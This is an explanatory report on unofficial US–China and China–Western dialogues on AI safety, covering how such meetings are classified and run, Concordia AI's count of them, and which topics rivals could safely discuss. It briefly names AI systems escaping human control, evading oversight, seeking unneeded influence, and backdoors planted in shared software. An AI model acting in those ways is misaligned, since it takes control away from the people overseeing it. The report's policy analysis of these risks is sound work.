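# Coverage and gaps in unofficial international dialogue on AI safety

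## What unofficial dialogues are and what counts as a gap

Unofficial dialogues on AI safety are private meetings where scientists, former officials, company staff and think-tank experts from rival countries discuss the dangers of AI without speaking for their governments. The best known bring together Americans and Chinese, whose countries host most of the leading AI companies.

The practice long predates the AI dialogues. From 1957, the Pugwash Conferences brought Soviet and Western scientists together to discuss nuclear arms control. Founders Pledge, a charity that has funded several of the AI dialogues, judges in *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* that there is strong evidence Pugwash was a major forum on the way to the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Unofficial channels also tend to continue when official ones break down. China suspended a series of military, law-enforcement and climate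 talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, as a former US diplomat recalled in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*.

If unofficial dialogues shape what governments later discuss, what they leave out matters. Critics have named many omissions, but these are harder to confirm, partly because the meetings are private and partly because people mean different things by "unofficial".

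### The three tracks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments, such as the meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the first intergovernmental dialogue on AI between the United States and China.

Track 2 means unofficial talks among people outside government, often including former officials. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term in 1981. One current example is a U.S.-China dialogue series on the digital economy, which held its eighth round in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. Former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry discussed semiconductors, AI and mobile networks, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

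Track 1.5 dialogues fall between Track 1 and Track 2. Serving officials, usually in a private capacity, meet with non-governmental experts. On 25 August 2026, Beijing hosted the third round of a China–US Track 1.5 dialogue with AI cooperation on the agenda. Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks took part, and the American side included the non-profit Asia Society, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

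Writers distinguish the last two differently. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, reserve Track 2 for meetings with no officials at all. Peter Jones, in his handbook *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, says Track 2 participants may include officials "acting in their private capacity". So a meeting that officials attend in a private capacity can be classed under different tracks in different lists.

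Chinese participants are harder still to classify. Qu Qiang, a professor at a Shenzhen institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, belonged to the Chinese delegation at the October 2025 round. He works for the state, because the Academy is a state body, but the delegation list gives him no government office. By the definitions above, he is a non-governmental participant. Organisations can be hard to classify too. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, call the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence a "quasi-government organization" because the central and city governments fund it. According to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, the Beijing Academy is also closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track 2 series for scientists.

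Founders Pledge would more or less give up the distinction. It argues that Chinese participants attend only with the Communist Party's permission, and that in many Track 2 dialogues both sides carry instructions from their governments and brief them afterwards. That describes fairly how influence flows, but it is a poor rule for classifying dialogues. Anyone can check whether a person holds office from a meeting's published list of participants. Closeness to power needs separate evidence, and it varies a great deal among people with the same formal status. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Xue Lan, a Chinese policy scholar, as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. His presence would not make a meeting Track 1.5, but he can probably get a message to the government more easily than most professors.

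### How a meeting works

Usually two institutions, one from each country, convene a series together. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations runs the digital economy series with the China-U.S. Green Fund. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing run one on AI and national security.

Foundations pay for much of this dialogue. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded the Brookings–Tsinghua series, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Founders Pledge estimates that one session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, including hotel and conference rooms and the briefings before and after. The charity defends good hotels and business-class flights because they attract senior people, and because organisers repeatedly told its researcher that the real progress happens at the bar.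 It also advises funders who worry about extreme risks to choose dialogues specifically about those risks. The topics covered therefore depend in part on donors' concerns.

Guest and colleagues give the fullest guidance on venues and participants, in a handbook for organisers. They drew on Pugwash, the general literature on Track 2 and their own knowledge of AI governance. They admit to limited experience of AI dialogues, so the handbook offers advice rather than a record of practice. They recommend neutral ground such as Singapore or Switzerland. The Brookings–Tsinghua group meets in third countries (and met online during the pandemic), while the digital economy group met in Beijing.

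In their handbook, Guest and colleagues recommend choosing participants who will follow the meeting's rules, look beyond official positions and have good connections to the groups the dialogue hopes to influence. These criteria are sensible, but each excludes some people. Choosing fluent English speakers also avoids the cost and difficulty of translation, but Guest and colleagues acknowledge that it excludes some promising participants. Inviting the same people every time builds trust but reduces the number of people who meet.

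Unofficial dialogues vary in what participants do. In Brookings' webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States* (2025), Chris Meserole, who helped found the Brookings–Tsinghua series, described its early methods. Each side circulated memos before the first rounds, and the most useful ones set out how it thought AI systems fail. The memos were meant to show each side that the other understood the dangers, because a side that doubts this has an excuse to skimp on its own safeguards and rush. Later the group worked through hypothetical crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of them, made sure players could never tell which country had caused the accident. When the group met in person, she put Americans and Chinese on the same team.

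These dialogues depend on confidentiality. Many follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who attended. The handbook recommends secrecy about who said what, but treats secrecy about attendance as a separate choice and suggests that organisers might name only some of the guests. Under such terms, people speak more freely and are less likely to be attacked at home for consorting with an adversary. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua series, said in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that governments also keep "total deniability" about the outcome.

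This secrecy applies to the public, but organisers expect both delegations to brief their own officials. Founders Pledge quotes a participant in a dialogue on AI and biology who assumed that someone at every meeting had the job of collecting information about the American side. He did not mind, because it got the message to Beijing faster.

After a dialogue, organisers may publish a great deal or nothing. The digital economy group talks off the record, then publishes pages of agreed recommendations that name both delegations. The Brookings–Tsinghua group published nothing for its first few years, then released a glossary of AI terms in August 2024. Other groups put out a signed statement or a short readout, and some deliberately publish nothing. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, told NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that she had joined several substantive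 dialogues on AI in Shanghai and Beijing that summer, and that people speak more candidly when they don't have to produce a public consensus.

### A short timeline

The Brookings–Tsinghua series held its first round in October 2019. Dialogues between China and Western countries multiplied in 2023, according to *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety. In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to open official talks. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that they made no meaningful progress. The Biden administration held no second round, and in 2025 the newsletter *AI Safety in China #21* remarked that the official dialogue might have stalled. Unofficial meetings continued, and the October 2025 participants described them as often the only working venue for substantive exchange.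 In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to resume official talks on AI.

### Four kinds of gap

A coverage gap is a topic, sector, country or group that is absent or rare in the dialogues and that someone has given a reason to include. The reasons differ depending on what is missing.

The first gaps to consider are in the topics discussed, above all frontier AI safety. This is work on severe risks from the most capable systems, namely misuse for weapons or cyberattacks and loss of human control. Participants sometimes identify such gaps themselves. The October 2025 group asked the two countries to set up a high-level dialogue in which leading AI companies and safety experts would discuss loss of control, because the technology was moving so quickly.

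A gap can also be a profession that is underrepresented. Xu and Sun wrote in 2024 that most participants in Track 2 dialogues on AI came from foreign policy and the military, with few technical experts or people from industry. They expect such a group to drift towards geopolitics. They think scientists would spot technical problems that diplomats miss and find it easier to keep politics out of the discussion. The claim about politics is debatable, because Pugwash organisers believed the same about physicists, who still brought their national loyalties to the meetings.

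Countries are the third case. Experts outside the United States and China know a lot about AI, and meetings of a few great powers can look illegitimate to everyone else. But Guest and colleagues point out that, among the ten countries that produce the most AI research, India is the only one besides the United States and China that is not a clear American ally. If organizers invited more people based on expertise, the Chinese side could easily feel that the guest list was stacked against it.

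The last kind of gap is in seniority, or access to decision-makers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" inside both governments, where the people who know how to test advanced models often lack political authority and those with authority lack that knowledge. The analysis concerns official talks, but an unofficial meeting can have the same problem if its organisers invite only scientists or only retired ambassadors.

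Closing one of these gaps may open another. Including more countries makes agreement harder, and a meeting of engineers may include nobody with access to ministers. It is therefore fairer to ask whether the dialogues together cover the subject than to fault a single meeting for what it lacks.

### Overlooked, excluded or merely unpublished

A topic can be missing from the public record because organisers deliberately kept it out. The handbook by Guest and colleagues advises them not to dwell on military uses of AI, since talk of national security encourages each side to think about winning rather than about accidents that would hurt both. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that discussing advanced AI may spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal how capable a country's systems are. It therefore recommends safer subjects, such as red lines that no developer should cross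 and lessons from outside audits. A safety dialogue that skips military AI may be following the handbook's advice, but the subject still needs to be discussed somewhere, as it is in the Brookings–Tsinghua series.

A topic can also look like a gap because participants discussed it but nobody published the discussion. Schneider recalled that the first scenarios she tried with the Brookings–Tsinghua group already included AI and nuclear use. In the years when the group published nothing, a researcher relying on published outputs could have listed that topic as one nobody had discussed.

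Whole meetings can be missing from the public record in this way. In July and October 2023, staff from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic and Canada's Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva. The meetings became public only the following January, when the Financial Times reported them, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. A list compiled from public sources in 2023 would have missed both meetings and understated Western AI companies' participation. It would not have understated the participation of the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu in these meetings, because they did not take part, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*.

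An omission is treated as an oversight when neither explanation fits, meaning that no organiser gave a reason for it, no participant remembers the subject coming up, and no other series took it on. This inference is weak because it relies on a lack of evidence, and private meetings often leave little public record.

A claim that the dialogues have a gap needs a list of meetings to count, a rule for classifying them, and a reason why the missing item matters. Without the rule, relabelling a meeting can create or close a gap. The reason is needed because every dialogue leaves out many topics that it has no need to cover.

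Xu and Sun's complaint about professions shows how the test works. They give good reasons for it, but their article contains neither a list nor a rule. The article links to a post on China–Western dialogues in Concordia AI's newsletter. Concordia AI had built a database of such meetings and had published the same finding, in similar words, three weeks before the article. The two claims probably count as one piece of evidence, and its strength depends on how Concordia AI built the database.

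## Counting the dialogues: the mapping studies

Concordia AI's database lists Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries, and may be the only published count of its kind. Concordia AI reported the results in *The State of AI Safety in China* on 14 May 2024, the day American and Chinese officials met in Geneva, and in a newsletter post, *The State of China-Western Track 1.5 and 2 Dialogues on AI*.

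It counted eight dialogues focused on AI since 2022, two of them mainly about frontier AI safety and governance. For comparison, it noted that the United States and China alone had at least 40 unofficial dialogues on all subjects. Most participants in the AI dialogues were foreign policy and military experts. Fewer were academic scientists, company representatives, or specialists in neighbouring fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity.

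### What went into the count

The database covers only dialogues between Chinese and Western participants. A meeting between Chinese and Indian experts would not qualify, so the database cannot show whether the dialogues neglect India. It can only help identify gaps in topics and professions.

The dialogues also had to focus on AI, which is harder to judge. The report's pages on dialogues don't specify how much of the agenda AI must fill. In a later case, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations series on the digital economy treated AI as one subject among several in October 2025, so some compilers would include it and others would not.

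The other case is a dialogue between the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). According to CISS (2025), their online meeting on 3 April 2025 had two themes, both about AI: cooperation and competition between China and the United States, and the spread of AI to developing countries. They met again on 15 October, and a second notice from CISS (2025) lists four topics, none of them AI: the global trade system, trade policy between the two countries, India, and several international groupings. Someone who checked only one of these meetings would list the series as a dialogue on AI if it was the April one, but not if it was the October one.

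Concordia AI is clearer about what it means by frontier AI. *The State of AI Safety in China* defines it as highly capable general-purpose models, plus narrower systems with dangerous capabilities, such as those used in bioengineering. The report leaves out lethal autonomous weapons and most work on protecting AI systems from theft or attack. If Concordia AI applied the same limits to the dialogues, as seems likely, a series on military AI could be one of the eight but not one of the two. The other six may therefore have spent considerable time on severe military dangers.

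Translation adds another difficulty because, as Concordia AI explains, the Chinese term for AI safety also means AI security. The two sides can also have different subjects in mind. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in some of the Track 2 exchanges, describes Chinese policymakers and industry people as concerned mainly with existing problems, such as American chip restrictions, registering models with regulators, and content rules. A compiler who relied on a meeting's title could easily classify a discussion of content rules as frontier safety. The agenda would be a better guide, but organisers often keep it private.

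Concordia AI used a tighter rule to count Chinese research groups in the same report. To qualify, a group needed a researcher who was among the last two or three authors, where senior researchers are usually listed, on at least three frontier safety papers. The count fell from 13 in October 2023 to 11, but only because Concordia AI had made its rule stricter. It believed that interest had grown. *AI Safety in China* (2025), Concordia AI's review of the previous year, put the number at 24 by December 2024. Without Concordia AI's explanation of the rule change, the earlier drop would have looked like a real decline. A rule change could have the same effect on counts of dialogues, which are even smaller.

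Concordia AI also has a stake in the subject. In July 2024 it hosted a forum on frontier AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai (Concordia AI, 2024). The speakers included Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who also helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In 2025 Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, said in *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the organization had recently run an international dialogue on preparing for AI crises, such as large cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

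These contacts probably help Concordia AI learn about meetings that outsiders miss. But it also organises some meetings on frontier safety itself, which gives it a reason to find that there are too few. That doesn't make its count wrong, but a second count by a group that doesn't organise such meetings would be useful.

### The arithmetic

Two of eight is 25%, but the exact figure deserves little weight because, with so few series, a single decision changes the share a lot. If Concordia AI had moved one series into or out of the frontier group, the share would have been 37.5% or 12.5%. If it missed two series, the true share could be as low as 20%, if neither was about frontier safety, or as high as 40%, if both were. Frontier safety is in the minority in all of these cases.

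The eight AI dialogues include those between China and any Western country, while the 40 are only between China and the United States. The United States and China have at least 40 dialogues in all, and no more than eight of them can be about AI, so AI's share is at most 20%. This limit also holds for China–Western dialogues as a whole, because the eight already include other Western countries, and adding those countries to the 40 can only increase the total. By the same reasoning, frontier safety accounts for at most 5%.

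These limits depend on Concordia AI having missed nothing and on both totals covering the same years. The report gives no dates for the 40 dialogues. If some ended before 2022, the true shares could be higher.

It is also unclear what share would be enough. Unofficial dialogues between two great powers have to cover trade, military crises, climate and much else, and nobody has proposed how many of them should be about AI. Two good series on frontier safety might be enough, while ten might achieve little if the same people attended them all. A share of 5% is therefore a reason to look for a gap, but not proof that there is one.

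Concordia AI found that 15 of 107 forums at the 2024 World AI Conference dealt with AI safety and governance, up from 10 of 133 the year before. These totals are firmer than any for unofficial dialogues, which have no common programme from which others could repeat the count.

The result also depends on whether one counts series or rounds. Concordia AI evidently counted series, because it describes IDAIS as one dialogue that had held two meetings, in October 2023 and March 2024. Counting rounds would give more weight to series that started earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that the six other series had each met twice a year from January 2022. By May 2024 they would have held about five rounds each, or 30 in total. If the two frontier series had each met twice, they would account for 4 of 34 rounds, or about 12%.

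Published figures for two series show the same effect. The Brookings–Tsinghua series held 14 rounds between October 2019 and June 2026, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Tsinghua side. IDAIS has met five times since October 2023, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. The two count equally as series, but IDAIS accounts for 5 of the 19 rounds, or 26%.

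IDAIS and the Brookings–Tsinghua series have both met about twice a year, but the Brookings–Tsinghua series is four years older. If it kept a steady pace, it held five or six rounds while both existed, so IDAIS accounts for nearly half of the rounds in that period. A fair count of rounds therefore has to cover the same period for every series.

Neither method measures how long participants spent on a topic. Concordia AI counted two dialogues "primarily focused on frontier AI safety". That count would exclude a national security series that spent a day of every meeting on loss of control, so it probably understates how often frontier safety is discussed.

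### The missing scientists and companies

Concordia AI is vaguer about participants' professions than about the dialogues' topics. *The State of AI Safety in China* describes participants as "mainly foreign policy and military experts" but gives no percentages. If someone who attends five rounds is counted five times rather than once, regular participants in the longest series could dominate the total.

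The finding also partly reflects the topics. If most of the eight series deal with national security, most participants will be soldiers and diplomats. By contrast, leading computer scientists convene IDAIS, and several Chinese industry representatives and policy experts attended its March 2024 meeting. Scientists and security experts may therefore both be well represented on average across the dialogues but seldom meet each other.

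Xu and Sun reported the same imbalance in June 2024 and gave three reasons for inviting more scientists and people from industry. They said these participants would bring technical expertise and make the discussion less political. They also said that AI companies play a large part in both countries, which equips company experts to advise on research, technical measures and rules.

The argument from expertise is the most convincing, since diplomats on their own cannot judge whether a proposed safety test would work. The argument about companies is also sound, but Xu and Sun should have added that company staff, who know what their employers could do, also have an interest in which rules governments adopt.

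Concordia AI agrees with Xu and Sun on whom to invite, but not necessarily on what to discuss. Concordia AI is concerned about severe risks from the most capable systems. Xu and Sun suggest joint research on algorithmic bias and deepfakes, and they value academics partly because academics tend not to discuss existential risks "with an alarmist attitude". An organiser who followed Xu and Sun's advice could bring in many more scientists and still leave frontier safety off the agenda.

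Their article adds little independent support because it links to Concordia AI's post. A version also appeared under Xu's name as *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders*, so a reader could see the same claim in three places and mistake it for three separate findings.

Sun may well have had evidence of his own. He works at CISS, which runs the series with Brookings, and he was one of the contributors to the June 2026 report who drew on experience of those talks. But that series is about AI and national security, so one would expect military experts to attend, and his experience there would be weak evidence about the other seven.

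The remedy also has support in the United States. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) lists Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues with industry and technical experts among its next steps. That suggests the idea appeals to people who work on American national security, but it doesn't show how many industry and technical experts already attend.

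Concordia AI's own recommendations are broader. After its findings on dialogues, *The State of AI Safety in China* repeats four of its earlier proposals for working with China on AI governance:

- agree on joint measures against frontier risks, such as international standards and evaluations
- exchange ideas for domestic regulation
- speed up safety research through academic collaboration and more international funding
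- share the benefits of AI widely, for example by including neglected languages in new models

A dialogue could take up any of these, but they don't say which new series to start or whom to invite.

### From eight to a dozen

At least one of the gaps began to close almost immediately. In April 2024 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, launched a forum on AI and biology. INHR, another organisation that runs dialogues on AI, added biology to its series the same year. Concordia AI called these the first discussions between China and the West on the overlap between AI and biological security, and said they addressed a gap it had pointed out. The forum started a month before *The State of AI Safety in China* listed biosecurity experts among those in short supply.

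The INHR case also shows that counting series can miss new subjects, because the total stays the same when an existing series takes one up. The range of subjects seems to have widened since. An essay in CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, lists loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks among the topics of recent Track 2 dialogues, but does not give the time spent on each.

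Concordia AI has published two more editions of its report, in 2025 and on 14 July 2026. Its *AI Safety in China* newsletter announced the 2026 edition. In the podcast, Tse quoted the 2025 edition's figure of about 31 research groups working on safety but gave no figure for dialogues.

The nearest thing to a new total comes from the Bloomberg Opinion columnist Catherine Thorbecke. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (September 2026), she wrote that Chinese and Western groups had held "a dozen such discussions" since 2023, meaning Track 1.5 and Track 2 talks. She gives no source for the number. She takes other figures from Concordia AI's annual report, including the growth in Chinese safety papers and the share of leading developers that publish safety results, so the dozen probably comes from there too, but this is a guess.

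A dozen is too few if "discussions" means individual meetings. IDAIS accounts for five. CISS held four rounds of a China–Europe dialogue on AI and international security in 2024 and 2025. American and Canadian company staff met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023, another group met in Thailand in May 2024, and Carnegie and CISS discussed AI in April 2025. That makes 13, without counting the Brookings–Tsinghua series. Either the dozen are series, or the source applied a narrower rule that Thorbecke doesn't mention.

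If the twelve are series, counted by the same rule as in 2024, the total has risen from eight to twelve. At least four series would then be new, because starting the period in 2023 instead of 2022 can only remove some of the original eight. This would be real growth, but only in the number of series that met at least once during the period. A series that held one meeting in 2023 and then collapsed would still be counted, so the total could keep rising while fewer people were talking.

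The column also omits how many of the dozen concern frontier safety, so it can't be used to update the finding of two in eight. If all eight original series are still in the count, the share has risen to half if the other four all concern frontier safety, and fallen to a sixth if none of those four do. The figure is therefore not evidence of whether the gap in frontier safety has closed.

Other overviews do not settle how many dialogues there are. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, published in January 2025, also notes an increase in Track 2 dialogues, but its summary gives no number. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes Track 2 work through its products, such as the consensus statements from IDAIS, and so misses any series that doesn't publish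 statements. CISS keeps a record of its own dialogues, which is useful for checking a list but covers only one organiser. No European institution, and no Chinese one besides Concordia AI, appears to have published a comparable survey.

### What a count leaves out

Any list made from public sources will miss some meetings, and organisers often intend this. The two sides of the Brookings–Tsinghua series "deliberately worked with discretion", according to Brookings, partly so that their governments could gain the confidence to talk directly. The meeting in Thailand took place within about a week of the official talks in Geneva, which received more press coverage. Readers learned about it because participants gave a reporter what DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) called a "rare preview". It was part of a continuing series whose earlier meetings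 had attracted even less notice.

Hidden meetings probably differ from the public ones, so counting them could change the shares. Scientists who want to warn the world about AI have good reason to publish a signed statement. Company staff have more reason to keep quiet, as they did about the Geneva meetings of 2023. Secrecy could therefore have exaggerated the shortage of company representatives more easily than any of Concordia AI's other findings about professions.

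A count also treats good and bad dialogues alike. In the 2024 total, IDAIS, whose meetings had produced two joint declarations, counted the same as any series that had produced nothing. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Tse suggested judging a dialogue's success by whether it takes up important topics that nobody was discussing before and whether it produces a consensus document. A database could easily record the documents, but it is much harder to establish from outside that a topic is new, because somebody may already have discussed it in private.

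Influence is even harder to measure by counting dialogues. Tse said that policymakers and other senior decision-makers at the crisis dialogue were surprised to learn that AI might enable large attacks on infrastructure within a few years. If that is right, the meeting changed what some of them expected. It would add at most one to Concordia AI's total, as would a meeting where everyone repeated what they had said the year before.

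## Comparing documents: which topics could be discussed

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, reported in ChinaTalk that Concordia AI now counts 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West, which is almost certainly where Thorbecke's dozen came from. Because a count shows only what the dialogues cover, identifying a gap also requires an idea of what they could usefully have covered.

Some researchers read what each country has published about AI and pick out subjects that both sides already care about, or that rivals could discuss without doing damage. Anyone can then check whether a dialogue has covered those subjects.

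This section distinguishes between shared topics, which both sides care about; safe topics, which rivals can discuss without giving away anything dangerous; and neglected topics, which no dialogue deals with. The US and China both care a great deal about American controls on chip exports, for example, but *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes keeping them out of talks on AI safety. Documents can show that a topic is shared and help people judge whether it is safe, but they can't show that it is neglected, because that depends on what participants discuss in the meetings.

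### What both countries already worry about

In an early comparison, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by officials, senior academics and people at leading AI companies. In both countries they found people worried about AI escaping human control and about an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves itself. They also noted that Chinese standards treat politically forbidden content as a security risk.

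Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to be comprehensive. Their collection therefore shows that each country has prominent people who take these risks seriously, but not how common such people are. Some of the joint statements they quote were produced at IDAIS, so part of their evidence of common ground came from a dialogue.

Saad Siddiqui and seven colleagues were more systematic in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, January 2025). They compared more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries in the original languages. They coded the documents for the risks each side perceives and the governance approaches it favours, then rated how far the two sides overlapped.

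The comparison found strong or moderate overlap in several areas. Both countries worried about algorithms that nobody can inspect and systems that fail unpredictably. Both also wanted many different groups to take part in governance and thought AI could itself improve safety.

American and Chinese companies differed more on testing for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon. American companies defined and tested for these capabilities, while Chinese companies acknowledged the practice but had not systematically adopted it, according to the study summary in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

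Before making recommendations, Siddiqui and colleagues dropped topics that they considered too sensitive or too closely tied to existing quarrels. A topic may therefore be missing from their list because both countries care about it too much. They assigned the remaining topics to four kinds of forum:

- **Governments:** national security matters, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and keeping them away from non-state actors
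- **Standards bodies:** reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail
- **Industry consortia:** content provenance, meaning ways to show where a piece of text or an image came from, with Chinese companies either joining existing groups or meeting separately
- **Track 2 dialogues:** new approaches to safety and governance, especially where the two sides already have something in common

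If this division is right, a Track 2 dialogue that never discusses dangerous-capability tests has left them to governments rather than overlooked them. But official talks had lapsed after the 2024 Geneva meeting, so the most serious topics on the list had been assigned to a forum that wasn't meeting.

The problem with the Track 2 assignment is instead that it is vague. Almost any subject can count as a new approach, so it would be hard to show that organisers had ignored the advice.

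One of the recommendations for governments later reached the official agenda. In 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the new talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, according to *China US Launch AI Dialogue*. The study may have had no influence on this, since keeping dangerous technology from terrorists is an obvious goal for two rival governments to share.

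Some of the American half of the comparison may also have gone out of date within days of publication. The study came out on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, so it could not take account of his decision to revoke President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That order had told federal agencies to promote AI safety and help develop international frameworks for managing risks. Sandia National Laboratories pointed out that agencies had already completed most of the tasks in the order, but that everything they had done under it was now open to review.

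The Chinese documents have changed too. In September 2025 an influential Chinese standards body released a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The Carnegie Endowment found that the new version covered a wider range of risks, including job losses and the use of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Someone repeating the comparison today would probably find more agreement on weapons than Siddiqui and his colleagues did.

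Ambiguous terms are a problem here, as they are in counting dialogues. Kimmel warned in ChinaTalk that when both countries call for reliable or controllable AI, one may mean protecting users and the other protecting its own technology industry from foreign threats. Reliability is one of the areas where the study found common ground.

Noelle Camp and Michael Bachman of Sandia National Laboratories were more pessimistic after looking at the two countries' policies in April 2025. They saw fundamental differences over the role of the United Nations and the values that rules on AI should reflect. Siddiqui and his colleagues had found agreement that many groups should take part in governance. Both findings can be right, because two governments may agree on broad participation and still disagree over whether it should happen through the United Nations.

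Even real overlap shows only that a conversation is possible. It doesn't show whether the conversation is already happening or would be useful. For example, both countries want AI to be reliable, so their companies have reason to work on that whether or not experts meet. A meeting may achieve more when one side knows something the other doesn't, as with dangerous-capability tests in January 2025. Ranking topics by overlap tends to place those conversations lower.

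### Which subjects are safe between rivals

*Topics for Track IIs*, a May 2024 paper by Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines what participants could discuss without harming their own country's security. It focuses on two dangers.

They call one of these proliferation, meaning the spread of knowledge about how to build AI with offensive or dual-use capabilities. Dual-use capabilities can serve both harmless and harmful ends. People who share safety research can spread this knowledge by accident. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements to steer a model, makes the model safer but also more useful to whoever controls it.

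The other danger is "unintended capabilities disclosure", when someone reveals, against a government's wishes, how advanced its country's AI is. This can happen indirectly. If a participant mentions that a company has started testing its models for a dangerous ability, the others may conclude that the models are close to having it. A rival could then prepare a defence, attack a weakness or behave more boldly.

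Guest and Williams are less certain that such leaks would speed up the race to build advanced AI. Formal models of these races have produced different results, and governments sometimes disclose military capabilities on purpose because it steadies relations. So they base their case for caution mainly on national security.

One test for a topic is whether people could discuss it usefully without unpublished technical details or unpublished information about what anyone's systems can do. In nearly all of the seven themes to which this test was applied, some questions passed and closely related ones did not.

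| Theme | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Company practices | Lessons from using outside auditors | Technical details of how a company audits its models |
| National rules | Whether to have one AI regulator or several | Urgent risks seen in unreleased models |
| International rules | Red lines and new institutions | Unpublished evidence of which abilities will emerge next |
| Preventing spread to other countries | Norms for publishing research | How companies protect their models from theft |
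| How disasters might happen | Published safety research | Problems seen in unreleased models |
| Technical safety methods | Detecting abnormal behaviour | Better use of human feedback in training |
| Testing models | Tests for the ability to evade human control | Tests for offensive abilities, such as knowledge of biological weapons |

Guest and Williams favour technical subjects that add little to what a model can do. Besides the detection of abnormal behaviour, they suggest research on keeping AI systems from seeking money or influence they don't need. They also suggest studying how AI systems interact, because even simple trading programs contributed to the 2010 "flash crash" in financial markets. This subject suits an international meeting particularly well, since the systems involved may belong to companies in different countries.

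An organiser who followed this advice would deliberately leave some serious topics off the agenda, including protection against theft and tests for weapons-related abilities. The brief doesn't show that any organiser did so.

Guest and Williams also do not say how much a government should give up to avoid the two dangers. They admit that many discussions would be more productive if participants could draw on unpublished experiments. A cautious meeting therefore mostly covers what participants could already have read. It can still show each side that the other understands the danger, as the early Brookings–Tsinghua memos were meant to do.

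Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, would accept a little leakage. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. The principle seems right to me as a matter of arithmetic,

 but nobody can yet measure either number reliably, so the participants would have to rely on judgement.

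### Where scientists could work together

Joint research exposes each side to more risk than conversation does. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four risks. Joint research could advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide, or help a rival more than oneself. It might also expose other secrets, since estimating the threat of AI cyberattacks to a power grid requires knowing how the grid works. Finally, it might give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

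They then rated four areas of research against those risks:

| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps a rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
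| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. AI inspectors could likewise confirm a specific claim without seeing everything else. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do.

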